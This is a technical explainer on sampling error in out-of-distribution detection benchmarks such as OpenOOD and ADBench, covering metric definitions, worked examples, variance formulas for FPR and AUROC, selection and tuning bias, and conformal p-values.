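# Sampling error in out-of-distribution detection benchmarks and its correction with conformal methods

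## How out-of-distribution detectors are scored on benchmarks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution a machine-learning model was built for. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to any input, even a photograph of something else, and often with high confidence. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and gives each input an OOD score, which should be low for in-distribution (ID) inputs and high for OOD ones.

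Researchers compare detectors on public benchmarks, which grade each detector on a finite set of test images. The grade can overstate the detector's performance by chance, depending on which images are in the test set. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, proposed replacing the usual grades with corrected ones that are conservative with a chosen probability. The usual grades need careful definition, partly because the field uses one name for two different quantities.

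### One benchmark run

A typical run starts from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) train a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 50,000 training images. They set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning and keep the other 9,000 as the ID test set. For OOD inputs they use other datasets, such as SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The classifier has no class for house numbers, so a good detector should give these photographs higher scores than the CIFAR-10 images.

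The simplest score in common use comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The classifier's final step, the softmax, outputs one non-negative number per class, and the numbers add up to one. The score is the largest of these numbers with a minus sign in front. An image that the classifier labels with 99% confidence scores −0.99, and one that it labels with 40% confidence scores −0.40. The higher score means the second image is judged more likely to be out-of-distribution.

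Softmax scores are unreliable as probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class a probability of 91% on average. The score still separated noise from real digits fairly well, because detection depends only on how the inputs rank, and real digits tended to score even higher.

To turn scores into decisions, the user picks a threshold τ and flags every input whose score is at or above it. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that accuracy is a poor measure of the result, because a detector that never flags anything is almost always right when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Researchers therefore count results separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

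### The definitions

With OOD as the positive class, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lowers one. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything.

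Two numbers summarise the curve. AUROC is the area under it, which is 1 for a detector that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for one that scores at random. FPR@TPR95 is the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%. It is the more practical measure because it gives the false alarm rate a user must accept to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. A higher AUROC is better, as is a lower FPR@TPR95.

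Each of these quantities has a true value, which is a probability over the population of inputs, and an empirical value, which is a count on the test set. X denotes a random ID input, Y a random OOD input and s the score. The test set contains n ID images and m OOD images.

| Quantity | True value | Empirical value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPR at τ | P(s(Y) ≥ τ) | number of OOD test scores ≥ τ, divided by m |
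| FPR at τ | P(s(X) ≥ τ) | number of ID test scores ≥ τ, divided by n |
| AUROC | P(s(Y) > s(X)), plus half the probability of a tie | number of (OOD, ID) pairs with the OOD score higher, ties counting half, divided by n × m |
| FPR@TPR95 | FPR at the τ where the true TPR is 95% | empirical FPR at the τ where the empirical TPR reaches 95% |

Papers report the values in the right-hand column. Users want to know the values in the middle column, but nobody can compute them because nobody has the full distribution of bird photographs or of house numbers.

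Even the true values of metrics such as AUROC depend on the ID and OOD distributions as well as the detector. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best possible score as the input's density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. No other score has a higher TPR at any given FPR. This ratio changes whenever the OOD distribution does, so a detector that is close to ideal for house numbers may be mediocre for textures.

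### Nine scores by hand

A small invented example shows how the counting works. To avoid minus signs, add 1 to every score, which shifts them all equally and leaves the order alone. Suppose five ID images get the scores 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.55, and four OOD images get 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60. The ID image at 0.55 is one that the classifier finds hard (its best guess reached only 45%), and the OOD image at 0.10 is one that it labels, wrongly, with 90% confidence. Lower the threshold past one score at a time:

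| Threshold | OOD flagged | TPR | ID flagged | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.12 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.10 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.07 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.04 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

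The curve is a staircase. Each OOD image moves it up by a quarter, and each ID image moves it right by a fifth:

```
TPR
1.00 |       +-----------+
0.75 |   +---+
0.50 |   |
0.25 +---+
0.00 +---+---+---+---+---+
     0  0.2 0.4 0.6 0.8  1   FPR
```

The area under the staircase splits into five columns, one per ID image, each 0.2 wide. Their heights from left to right are 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × 4 = 0.80.

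Each column's height is the share of OOD images that score above that column's ID image, so adding up the columns is the same as counting correctly ordered pairs. The OOD image at 0.10 scores above three ID images, those at 0.30 and 0.40 score above four each, and the one at 0.60 scores above all five. That makes 16 of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, or 0.80 again. The argument works for any n and m, which is why people describe AUROC as the probability that a random OOD input outscores a random ID input. The number of pairs can make the estimate seem more reliable than it is. A run with 9,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images has 90 million pairs, but they come from only 19,000 images.

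FPR@TPR95 can be read from the table. With four OOD images, the TPR moves in steps of 25 percentage points and never equals 95%, so one takes the highest threshold that gives a TPR of at least 95%. That threshold is 0.10, where the detector catches all four OOD images and the FPR is 40%. (At a threshold of 0.30, the TPR would be 75% and the FPR 20%.) The lowest-scoring OOD image alone determines which threshold is used. If it had scored 0.13 instead of 0.10, the FPR@TPR95 would have been 20%, while the AUROC would only have risen from 0.80 to 0.85.

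### Two meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

This report has so far treated OOD as the positive class, but many papers treat ID as positive. In those papers, a "true positive" is an ID input that the detector accepts as ID, and a "false positive" is an OOD input that it accepts as ID.

On this reading, "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With the nine scores above, the detector must accept all five ID images to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.55, the score of the hard ID image. Three of the four OOD images also score at or below 0.55, so the FPR is 75%.

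So the same detector on the same nine images has an "FPR at 95% TPR" of 40% or of 75%, depending on a labelling choice that a results table may omit. Both numbers are correct, but the 40% is a rate of false alarms and the 75% is a rate of misses, at two different thresholds. On the ROC curve above, the 40% is the FPR where the TPR is 95%, and the 75% is 100% minus the TPR where the FPR is 5%. Knowing one number does not determine the other.

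AUROC doesn't have this problem because it stays the same when the classes are swapped. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that swapping the classes also flips the sign of the scores, which reverses the order of any two scores. The 16 correctly ordered pairs therefore remain correctly ordered.

A third common metric is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, so this metric also depends on how common positives are in the test set. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test of CIFAR-10 against SUN, a dataset of photographed scenes, the detector scores 89% with ID inputs as positive and 97% with OOD inputs as positive. Random scoring would get 33% and 67%. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both versions because of this dependence.

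Papers differ on whether in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) samples count as positive. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts ID samples as positive. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues count OOD samples as positive and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent, although Hendrycks and Gimpel call the ID test images positive when they set up their vision experiments. Among recent papers, Paplhám and colleagues treat OOD as positive, while *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) treats ID as positive, defining FPR@95 as the fraction of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID data.

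The choice of positive class also determines how the images are used. If OOD is positive, the OOD sample sets the threshold and the FPR is an average over the n ID images. These roles are swapped if ID is positive, so the FPR is an average over the m OOD images. Readers therefore need to know the convention to tell how many images were used to compute a published FPR. Novello and colleagues treat OOD as positive and correct the false-alarm rate on ID inputs, so an unqualified "FPR" from here on means that rate.

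### OpenOOD and ADBench

Novello and colleagues tried their correction on two existing benchmarks. One of them, OpenOOD, is for image classifiers. Yang and colleagues built it because papers were hard to compare. Some authors reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and some popular tests had saturated, with scores above 99%. The first version put 35 methods from OOD detection and neighbouring fields into one codebase. Version 1.5 supports 40 methods and adds larger tests based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

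For each ID dataset, OpenOOD sorts the OOD datasets into a near group, whose images resemble the ID images in style and differ mainly in what they show, and a far group, whose images look very different. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, version 1.5 puts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain small pictures of objects, in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. The curators also remove OOD images that belong to an ID class, including about 1,200 from Tiny ImageNet. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that "near" is hard to define by meaning, so for ImageNet they sort the OOD datasets by how poorly detectors perform on them in practice. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same CIFAR-10 groups.

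A method's main result is its AUROC averaged over the datasets in a group. On CIFAR-10, the maximum-softmax score gets 88.03% on the near group and 90.73% on the far group, averaged over three training runs. A variant that rescales the classifier's outputs before the softmax gets 88.09% and 90.97%. Gaps this small are common between neighbouring methods in the table, so it matters how much a score could change with the random choice of test examples.

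Zhang and colleagues addressed another source of inflated scores. Some earlier authors had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they later tested on, so version 1.5 supplies separate images for tuning. This prevents information from leaking out of the test set, but it doesn't correct the sampling error that comes from a finite test set.

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) covers a related problem, anomaly detection in tables such as medical records or financial transactions. It compares 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. Fourteen of the algorithms are unsupervised, meaning that they learn without labelled anomalies. The anomalies usually come from the same table as the normal rows instead of a separate dataset, and the training data may contain some too. As before, a higher score means more anomalous, and AUROC is a main metric. Han and colleagues train on 70% of each table, test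 on the remaining 30%, and average the results over three repetitions.

The test sets in ADBench can be very small. Han and colleagues describe most of the existing datasets they gathered as relatively small, so they added ten larger ones made from images and text. A hypothetical table of 1,000 rows with 5% anomalies would have a test portion of 300 rows, 15 of them anomalies. Catching 14 of the 15 gives a TPR of 93.3%, so reaching a TPR of 95% requires catching all 15. The lowest-scoring anomaly alone then sets the threshold, as in the nine-score example.

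Image benchmarks are larger but vary a great deal. Rozumnyi and colleagues list the OOD sets in use alongside ImageNet in September 2026, next to their own new one, which consists of images that had sat in ImageNet's validation set under a wrong label and belong to none of its classes. All of them face the same 48,365 ID images. A selection:

| OOD test set | Images |
| --- | --- |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 |
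| ImageNet-O | 2,000 |
| Textures | 5,640 |
| NINCO | 5,879 |
| Places | 10,000 |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 |
| SSB-easy | 50,000 |

The largest test set is about 76 times the size of the smallest. OpenOOD's averages do not account for such differences. Its near-OOD group for ImageNet consists of SSB-hard and NINCO, and each counts for half of the group's AUROC, although SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images.

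## In what sense a score from a finite test set is optimistic

Because test set sizes differ so much, some published scores are far noisier than others. It is less obvious whether the scores are also too good. Novello and colleagues write that benchmark results can be "overly optimistic" because the test set is finite, but Rozumnyi and colleagues write that the size of an OOD dataset "affects the accuracy of the FPR@95 estimate, but not its expected value". These claims seem contradictory, since a number that is right on average can't also be systematically too good.

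A score from a finite test set can be optimistic because of luck, selection or tuning. Luck means that the test set happens to suit a fixed detector. Selection means that someone runs many detectors on one test set and reports the best result. Tuning means that someone uses the test data to adjust the detector. Luck averages out over test sets, but selection and tuning raise the score on average.

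### One detector and one test set

Suppose a detector's weights and threshold are fixed before the test images are drawn, and let p be its true FPR at that threshold. For each of the n ID test images, let Z be 1 if the detector flags the image and 0 if it doesn't. Each Z has expected value p, so their average, the empirical FPR, also has expected value p for any n.

The argument for AUROC is the same. Each pair of one OOD and one ID image contributes 1, ½ or 0 to the count, and its expected contribution is the true AUROC. Pairs that share an image are not independent, but the expected value of a sum is still the sum of the expected values.

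Sampling errors cancel over all the test sets that one might have drawn, but a benchmark has only one. Roughly half of the possible test sets make the detector look better than it is, and one cannot tell from the score whether the benchmark uses one of them. The split can be lopsided when errors are rare. For example, a detector with a true FPR of 1% has a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of raising no false alarm on 50 images and so having a reported FPR of zero.

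Novello and colleagues note that the fluctuations can go either way. They are concerned with safety-critical systems and certification, where underreporting a false alarm rate does more harm than overreporting it. An unbiased estimate is too low about half the time. They want an estimate that rarely is, and they accept a loss of precision to get it, acknowledging that the corrected metrics are "not necessarily better approximations" of the true values. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe the average over test sets, whereas Novello and colleagues describe the risk with a single test set.

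### The sampling error of a false positive rate

The size of that risk follows from the same variable Z. Since Z is 0 or 1, its square equals itself, so the expected value of Z² is also p. The variance of Z is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). For n independent images the variances add up to n × p(1 − p), and dividing the sum by n to get an average divides the variance by n²:

```
Var(empirical FPR) = p(1 − p) / n
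standard error     = √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

The standard error is the typical distance between the empirical and the true value. It is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 1/(2√n), and halving it takes four times as many images. With the 9,000 ID images of OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test and an FPR of 30%, it is 0.48 percentage points. With the 285 normal rows of the hypothetical ADBench table described earlier, it is 2.7 points. (The next section gives the exact distribution behind this error.)

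Rozumnyi and colleagues apply the formula to their 655 OOD images. Their "FPR" is the fraction of OOD images the detector misses, so the sample size is the number of OOD images. With 655 images, the standard error is at most 1.95 percentage points, whatever the true rate. At the 65.0% they observed for EVA02-L, one of their strongest classifiers, it is 1.86 points. On the hardest of the other full datasets, the FPR is 16.8 points lower, a difference of about nine standard errors.

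They also checked the formula by simulation. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other OOD datasets and recomputed the rate on every subset for eight classifiers. For each classifier and dataset, they chose the best of 21 detectors on the full dataset and used it for every subset. The average rate over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the full-dataset rate in all 112 combinations of classifier and dataset. The standard deviation across subsets, averaged over the datasets, was between 1.39 and 1.80 points depending on the classifier.

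Individual datasets vary more, in the way p(1 − p) predicts. For EVA02-L, the standard deviation was 0.43 points on a set of plant photographs, where the detector accepts 1.2% of the images, and 1.89 points on a set where it accepts 48%. For ImageNet-O, which has 2,000 images, the formula gives 1.50 points, but the standard deviation across subsets was only 1.23. Each subset of 655 images is about a third of that dataset, so the subsets overlap heavily, and the standard correction for drawing without replacement lowers the prediction to 1.23 as well.

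The close agreement isn't surprising, because random subsets of a fixed pool satisfy the formula's assumptions by construction. The 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k are all the images from one validation set that passed the annotators' checks, so it is harder to say what they are a random sample of. Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.86-point figure rests on the assumption that the images are independent draws from some underlying distribution of OOD images.

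A sampling error of this size barely changes the overall ranking of detectors. The rankings of the 21 detectors on a 655-image subset and on the full dataset had an average rank correlation of 0.95 or more. But on Fi-ImageNet-1k the best two detectors are never more than 2.8 points apart, and with EVA02-L they tie at 65.0%, so their order means little.

### The sampling error of AUROC

AUROC is an average over pairs, and pairs that share an image tend to err together. In 1982 Hanley and McNeil published a variance formula that accounts for the sharing. With A for the true AUROC, n ID images and m OOD images, it is:

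```
Var(AUROC) = [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²) ] / (n × m)
```

Q1 is the probability that two random OOD inputs both outscore the same random ID input. Q2 is the probability that one random OOD input outscores two random ID inputs.

The term A(1 − A) is the variance of the indicator for whether a single pair is in the right order. It would be the only term if all pairs were independent.

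The term with Q1 comes from pairs that share an ID image. If such pairs were independent, Q1 would equal A² and the term would vanish. Q1 is larger because some ID images score unusually high, which makes them harder for nearly all OOD images to outscore. In the nine-score example, only one of four OOD images outscored the hard ID image at 0.55, while all four outscored three other ID images. After division by n × m, this term is roughly (Q1 − A²)/n, so it measures the error due to the choice of ID images.

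The Q2 term does the same for pairs that share an OOD image. It is roughly (Q2 − A²)/m and measures the error due to the choice of OOD images.

Hanley and McNeil approximate the two probabilities by Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact when the scores follow exponential distributions. For an AUROC of 0.9, these give Q1 = 0.8182 and Q2 = 0.8526, while A² = 0.81. With 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images:

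```
A(1 − A)              =  0.09
999 × (0.8182 − 0.81) =  8.17
999 × (0.8526 − 0.81) = 42.59
sum                   = 50.85
variance              = 50.85 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000509
standard error        = 0.0071
```

That is 0.71 points on the percentage scale that benchmark tables use. A differently shaped score distribution changes this figure only slightly here. The formula for normally distributed scores in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (Shu and Zou, 2022) gives 0.67 points for the same case.

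The same calculation for other test sets, always with a true AUROC of 0.9:

| ID images | OOD images | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.36 |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 48,365 | 655 | 0.81 |
| 285 | 15 | 5.4 |

The smaller sample largely determines the standard error. Increasing the ID set from 1,000 to 9,000 images barely reduces the error if the OOD set stays at 1,000. With 655 OOD images, the standard error would still be 0.81 points even with unlimited ID images. Swapping the ID and OOD sample sizes changes the error in the table because the exponential approximation gives the OOD term about five times the weight of the ID term at this AUROC. With normal scores of equal spread, the two terms have equal weight, so samples of 1,000 and 9,000 give the same error in either order.

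For 9,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images, treating all the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.003 points, about 70 times too small.

*Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) points out that the original version of the formula can underestimate the variance and recommends dividing by (n − 1)(m − 1) instead of n × m. It also subtracts a quarter of the probability of a tie from the first term. The new divisor matters more for small test sets. It increases the variance by 0.2% with 1,000 images on each side, and by 7.5% with 285 normal rows and 15 anomalies.

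### The extra noise in FPR@TPR95

The binomial formula assumes a fixed threshold, but for FPR@TPR95 the benchmark estimates the threshold from the m OOD scores. If the OOD sample happens to contain too few low scores, the estimated threshold is too high and the reported FPR is too low.

At the estimated threshold, the true TPR is not exactly 95%. It varies from one OOD sample to the next with a standard deviation of about √(0.95 × 0.05/m). How much this matters depends on r, the number of points by which the FPR changes when the TPR changes by one point. This r is the density of ID scores at the threshold divided by the density of OOD scores there. The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add:

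```
Var(FPR@TPR95) ≈ p(1 − p)/n + r² × 0.95 × 0.05/m
```

Near a TPR of 95%, the threshold is in the thin lower tail of the OOD scores and often in the middle of the ID scores, so r can be large. Suppose both groups have normal scores with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.9. The true FPR@TPR95 is then 43%, and r is 3.8. With 1,000 images in each group, the fixed-threshold error is 1.6 points. The TPR has a standard error of only 0.7 points, but multiplying by r makes this 2.6 points of FPR. The combined standard error is 3.1 points, nearly twice what the binomial formula alone gives. Raising n alone to 9,000 lowers it only to 2.7 points.

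Medical statisticians study the reverse of this quantity, the TPR at a fixed FPR. For normal scores, *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) gives a confidence interval whose width also depends on both sample sizes. The binomial formula was adequate for Rozumnyi and colleagues because they set their threshold on 48,365 ID images. A sample that large determines the ID acceptance rate to about 0.1 points, and under the same normal model the remaining uncertainty adds less than half a point of error to the rate on OOD images.

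Estimating the threshold also introduces an optimistic bias. On average, 20 random scores divide a distribution into 21 equally likely parts. With 20 OOD images, the empirical TPR reaches 95% at the second-lowest score. Two of the 21 parts lie below that score, so the true TPR there averages 90.5% rather than 95%. In the normal example, the reported FPR@TPR95 would average roughly 35%, against a true value of 43%. With 1,000 OOD images the bias shrinks to about 0.2 points, so it is negligible for the large image benchmarks but not for tabular datasets with a handful of anomalies.

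### Picking the best of many detectors

If 20 detectors are equally good and someone reports only the highest test score, that score is biased upward, even though each detector's score is unbiased on its own. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. With 1,000 in-distribution images, 1,000 out-of-distribution images and a true AUROC of 0.9, that is 1.3 points. A single detector's score is too high about half the time, but the highest of 20 is almost always too high, because the chance that all 20 fall below the true value is about one in a million.

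*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates the effect with classifiers that predict the toss of a fair coin. One such classifier has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 tosses right. Among 1,000 independent classifiers, there is an 18% chance that at least one does so. That classifier would appear able to predict coin tosses, even without overfitting or data leakage. Møllersen and Holsbø distinguish the expected performance of the best classifier from the best observed performance. Leaderboards show the best observed performance, which readers tend to mistake for the expected performance of the best classifier.

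The errors of real detectors are correlated, because the detectors are scored on the same test images and often use the same classifier. This correlation reduces the winner's expected excess. If the errors of every two scores have correlation ρ, each error splits into a shared part and a private part. The shared part moves all 20 scores equally, so it does not affect which detector wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the private part contributes to the excess. Its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error, so the winner's expected excess is 1.87 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors.

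Shu and Zou simulated how strongly the AUROCs of two tests correlate when both use the same subjects. Their figures for equal spread in the two groups give the following excesses for the best of 20:

| Correlation of the scores | Correlation of the AUROCs | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points, with 1,000 + 1,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.87 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.72 | 1.2 |
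| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.7 |

Even with a strong correlation, the excess is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring methods in OpenOOD's tables. It would be smaller if the detectors differed a lot in quality, since the best one would then score highest on almost any test set.

The 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k is the best of 21 detectors' results, selected on the same 655 images used to measure it. If all 21 detectors were equally good and had independent errors, this selection would make the rate about 3.5 points too low. The actual bias must be smaller, because the 21 rates on EVA02-L range from 65% to 87% and only about eight are within 2.2 points of the best. The bias makes the dataset look easier than it is, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that the dataset is hard.

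Selection can't fully explain why leading models often perform worse on new data, although Møllersen and Holsbø blame it for the drop. In one of their examples, accuracy fell by around 10% on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A model with 95% accuracy on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good and independent models would score only about 0.7 points above its true accuracy. Most of a 10% drop must have another cause, such as differences between the old and new images.

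### Tuning on the test data

Tuning a detector on the test images is partly selection. Trying 20 values of a constant and keeping the best is the same as picking the best of 20 detectors. Because these detectors have highly correlated errors, chance alone raises the best score only slightly. Zhang and colleagues supply separate tuning images to guard against this.

Tuning can do more damage than this comparison suggests, because the detector may learn to recognise the particular OOD dataset. Lee and Kang measured this effect in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (October 2026). They split each OOD dataset into two halves, fitted a detector on one half and tested it on the other. They then fitted the same kind of detector on the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same images. Neither detector had seen the test images, so any difference between their results comes from the first having seen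 other images from the same dataset.

The simplest detector they fitted has one adjustable constant. It combines an image's distance to the nearest class with the variance of its distances to all the classes, and the constant sets the weight of the variance. Larger fits combine 13 such features or use the classifier's full internal feature vector. The AUROCs below are averages over 11 ImageNet classifiers and over six CIFAR-100 architectures:

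| What they fitted | ImageNet-1k, same dataset | ImageNet-1k, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 features | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Full feature vector | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Fitting a single constant inflates the AUROC by 0.52 points on ImageNet-1k and by 1.53 on CIFAR-100. Fitting the full feature vector inflates it by 7.26 and 19.82 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the detector fitted with the full vector scores almost 14 points higher than one with no fitting, but on an unseen dataset it scores 6 points lower.

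Ordinary overfitting would grow with the number of adjustable parameters, but when Lee and Kang raised that number from 13 to 540,000 with the same 13 features, the inflation rose by only 1.61 points. More test images would not remove the inflation, because it comes from differences between OOD datasets and would remain even if each dataset were infinitely large. Lee and Kang found no inflation on either benchmark when they chose the single constant on OpenOOD's validation dataset.

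### Variation between training runs

Many OOD papers print a "±" after each score. In OpenOOD's tables, it is the standard deviation over three training runs, not the sampling error. Zhang and colleagues train the classifier three times from different random starting points and test all three versions on the same images. For ImageNet-1k, they use a single existing classifier and report no "±".

Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, print both metrics in this format. These are four of the methods they compare, on the near-OOD groups:

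| Score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR@95 | CIFAR-100 FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 48.17 ± 3.92 | 54.80 ± 0.33 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 61.34 ± 4.63 | 55.62 ± 0.61 |
| ReAct | 87.11 ± 0.61 | 63.56 ± 7.33 | 56.39 ± 0.34 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 34.01 ± 0.38 | 61.22 ± 0.14 |

The energy score is a smoothed maximum of the classifier's raw outputs. ReAct first caps unusually large internal activations, and the nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to similar training images. It is unclear which class counts as positive for the FPR in this table. Denipitiyage and colleagues define the FPR with ID as positive, but their AUROCs for these methods are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, who count OOD as positive. If the FPRs come from the same source, they are false alarm rates on ID images.

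Either way, the spread on CIFAR-10 is much larger than sampling error. For the energy score, 9,000 ID images give a standard error of 0.5 points at a fixed threshold. Including the threshold noise from the normal example raises this to about 1 point, assuming 10,000 OOD images, but the runs differ by 4.63 points. Sampling error also can't explain why ReAct varies about 20 times as much on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, since both benchmarks use 9,000 ID test images.

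These standard deviations are rough because each comes from only three runs. If the variation between runs is normal, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the reported value to about six times it, so the true value behind the reported 4.63 could easily be 3 or 10.

The "±" can be small even when the sampling error is large. All three runs share one test set, so if its images happen to be easy, all three scores tend to be too high, and the spread between them may not show it. The nearest-neighbour score varies by 0.14 points between runs on CIFAR-100, which is less than the sampling error of its FPR. The spread between runs helps someone who will train a new classifier predict how the method will perform, but someone who wants to know the true false alarm rate of a classifier they have already trained needs the sampling error.

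Most of the variation between runs seems to come from the classifier rather than the detector. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tests a detector from five random starting points on CIFAR-10 and reports that these mattered much less than the classifier's starting point.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 classifiers trained with different methods, which is a bigger change than repeating a run. The type of OOD data, such as near or far, accounts for 34% of the variance in AUROC, more than any other factor. But the training method still matters enough that a detector's rank on one standard classifier poorly predicts its rank on others.

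## Conformal p-values and why they can fail for a particular calibration set

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that attach error probabilities to a model's outputs. It gives the exact distribution of the sampling error in a false positive rate. Novello and colleagues take the theory from *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022), which treats OOD detection as a statistical test.

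### Detection as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test measures how surprising an observation would be if a default assumption, the null hypothesis, were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the input is ID. The p-value of an input x is the probability that a random ID input X scores at least as high, P(s(X) ≥ s(x)). If 2% of ID inputs score at least as high as x, its p-value is 0.02. This doesn't mean that x has a 2% chance of being ID, because that chance also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

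This p-value equals the true FPR at the threshold s(x), so nobody can compute it exactly. The conformal p-value replaces it with a count over a calibration set of n ID inputs not used in training. In a benchmark, the ID test set serves as the calibration set.

```
p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)
```

Without the two ones, the formula would give the empirical FPR at the threshold s(x). The ones add the new input to the count, so it is ranked among n + 1 scores. Suppose the calibration set is the five ID images from the nine-score example, with scores 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.55. A new image with a score of 0.30 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is (1 + 1)/6, or 0.33. An image with a score of 0.60 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Without the ones, its p-value would be zero, as if no ID image could score that high, although a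 sixth ID image has a one-in-six chance of scoring above the other five.

A conformal p-value computed from n calibration images is never smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a test at the 5% false alarm level needs at least 19 calibration images to flag anything. With five, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, and the test can't flag any input, however strange.

Papers differ on the direction of the inequality. Bates and colleagues give outliers low scores, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one. Novello and colleagues give OOD inputs high scores, but their printed formula also counts the scores at or below the new one, which would give the inputs with the highest scores the largest p-values. This must be a mistake, because their definition of the exact p-value and their formula linking p-values to the FPR both count the scores at or above. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2024)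 print the formula as given here in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*.

### Why the p-value is valid on average

A user who tolerates a false alarm rate of α flags every input with p(x) ≤ α. A new ID input is then flagged with probability at most α. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls this result "almost obvious", and a ranking argument is enough to prove it.

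Suppose the n calibration scores and the new score are ranked from highest to lowest, with no ties. If the new input is ID, nothing distinguishes it from the calibration inputs, so it is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. Its p-value is its position divided by n + 1. It is flagged when its p-value is at most α, which happens in the first ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ positions (the brackets mean rounding down). An ID input is therefore flagged with probability ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value, because the formula counts equal scores, so they cannot make a flag more likely.

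The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new input from the calibration inputs is called exchangeability. It means that reordering the n + 1 inputs doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. A later section covers what happens when exchangeability fails. The calibration images must also be separate from the training images. A classifier tends to be more confident on images it has trained on, so calibration scores from those images would be too low, and new ID images would rank too high too often.

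The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score. Validity limits false alarms, but a detector still needs a good score to catch OOD inputs. A detector that scores at random, for example, has valid p-values but flags only a share α of the OOD inputs.

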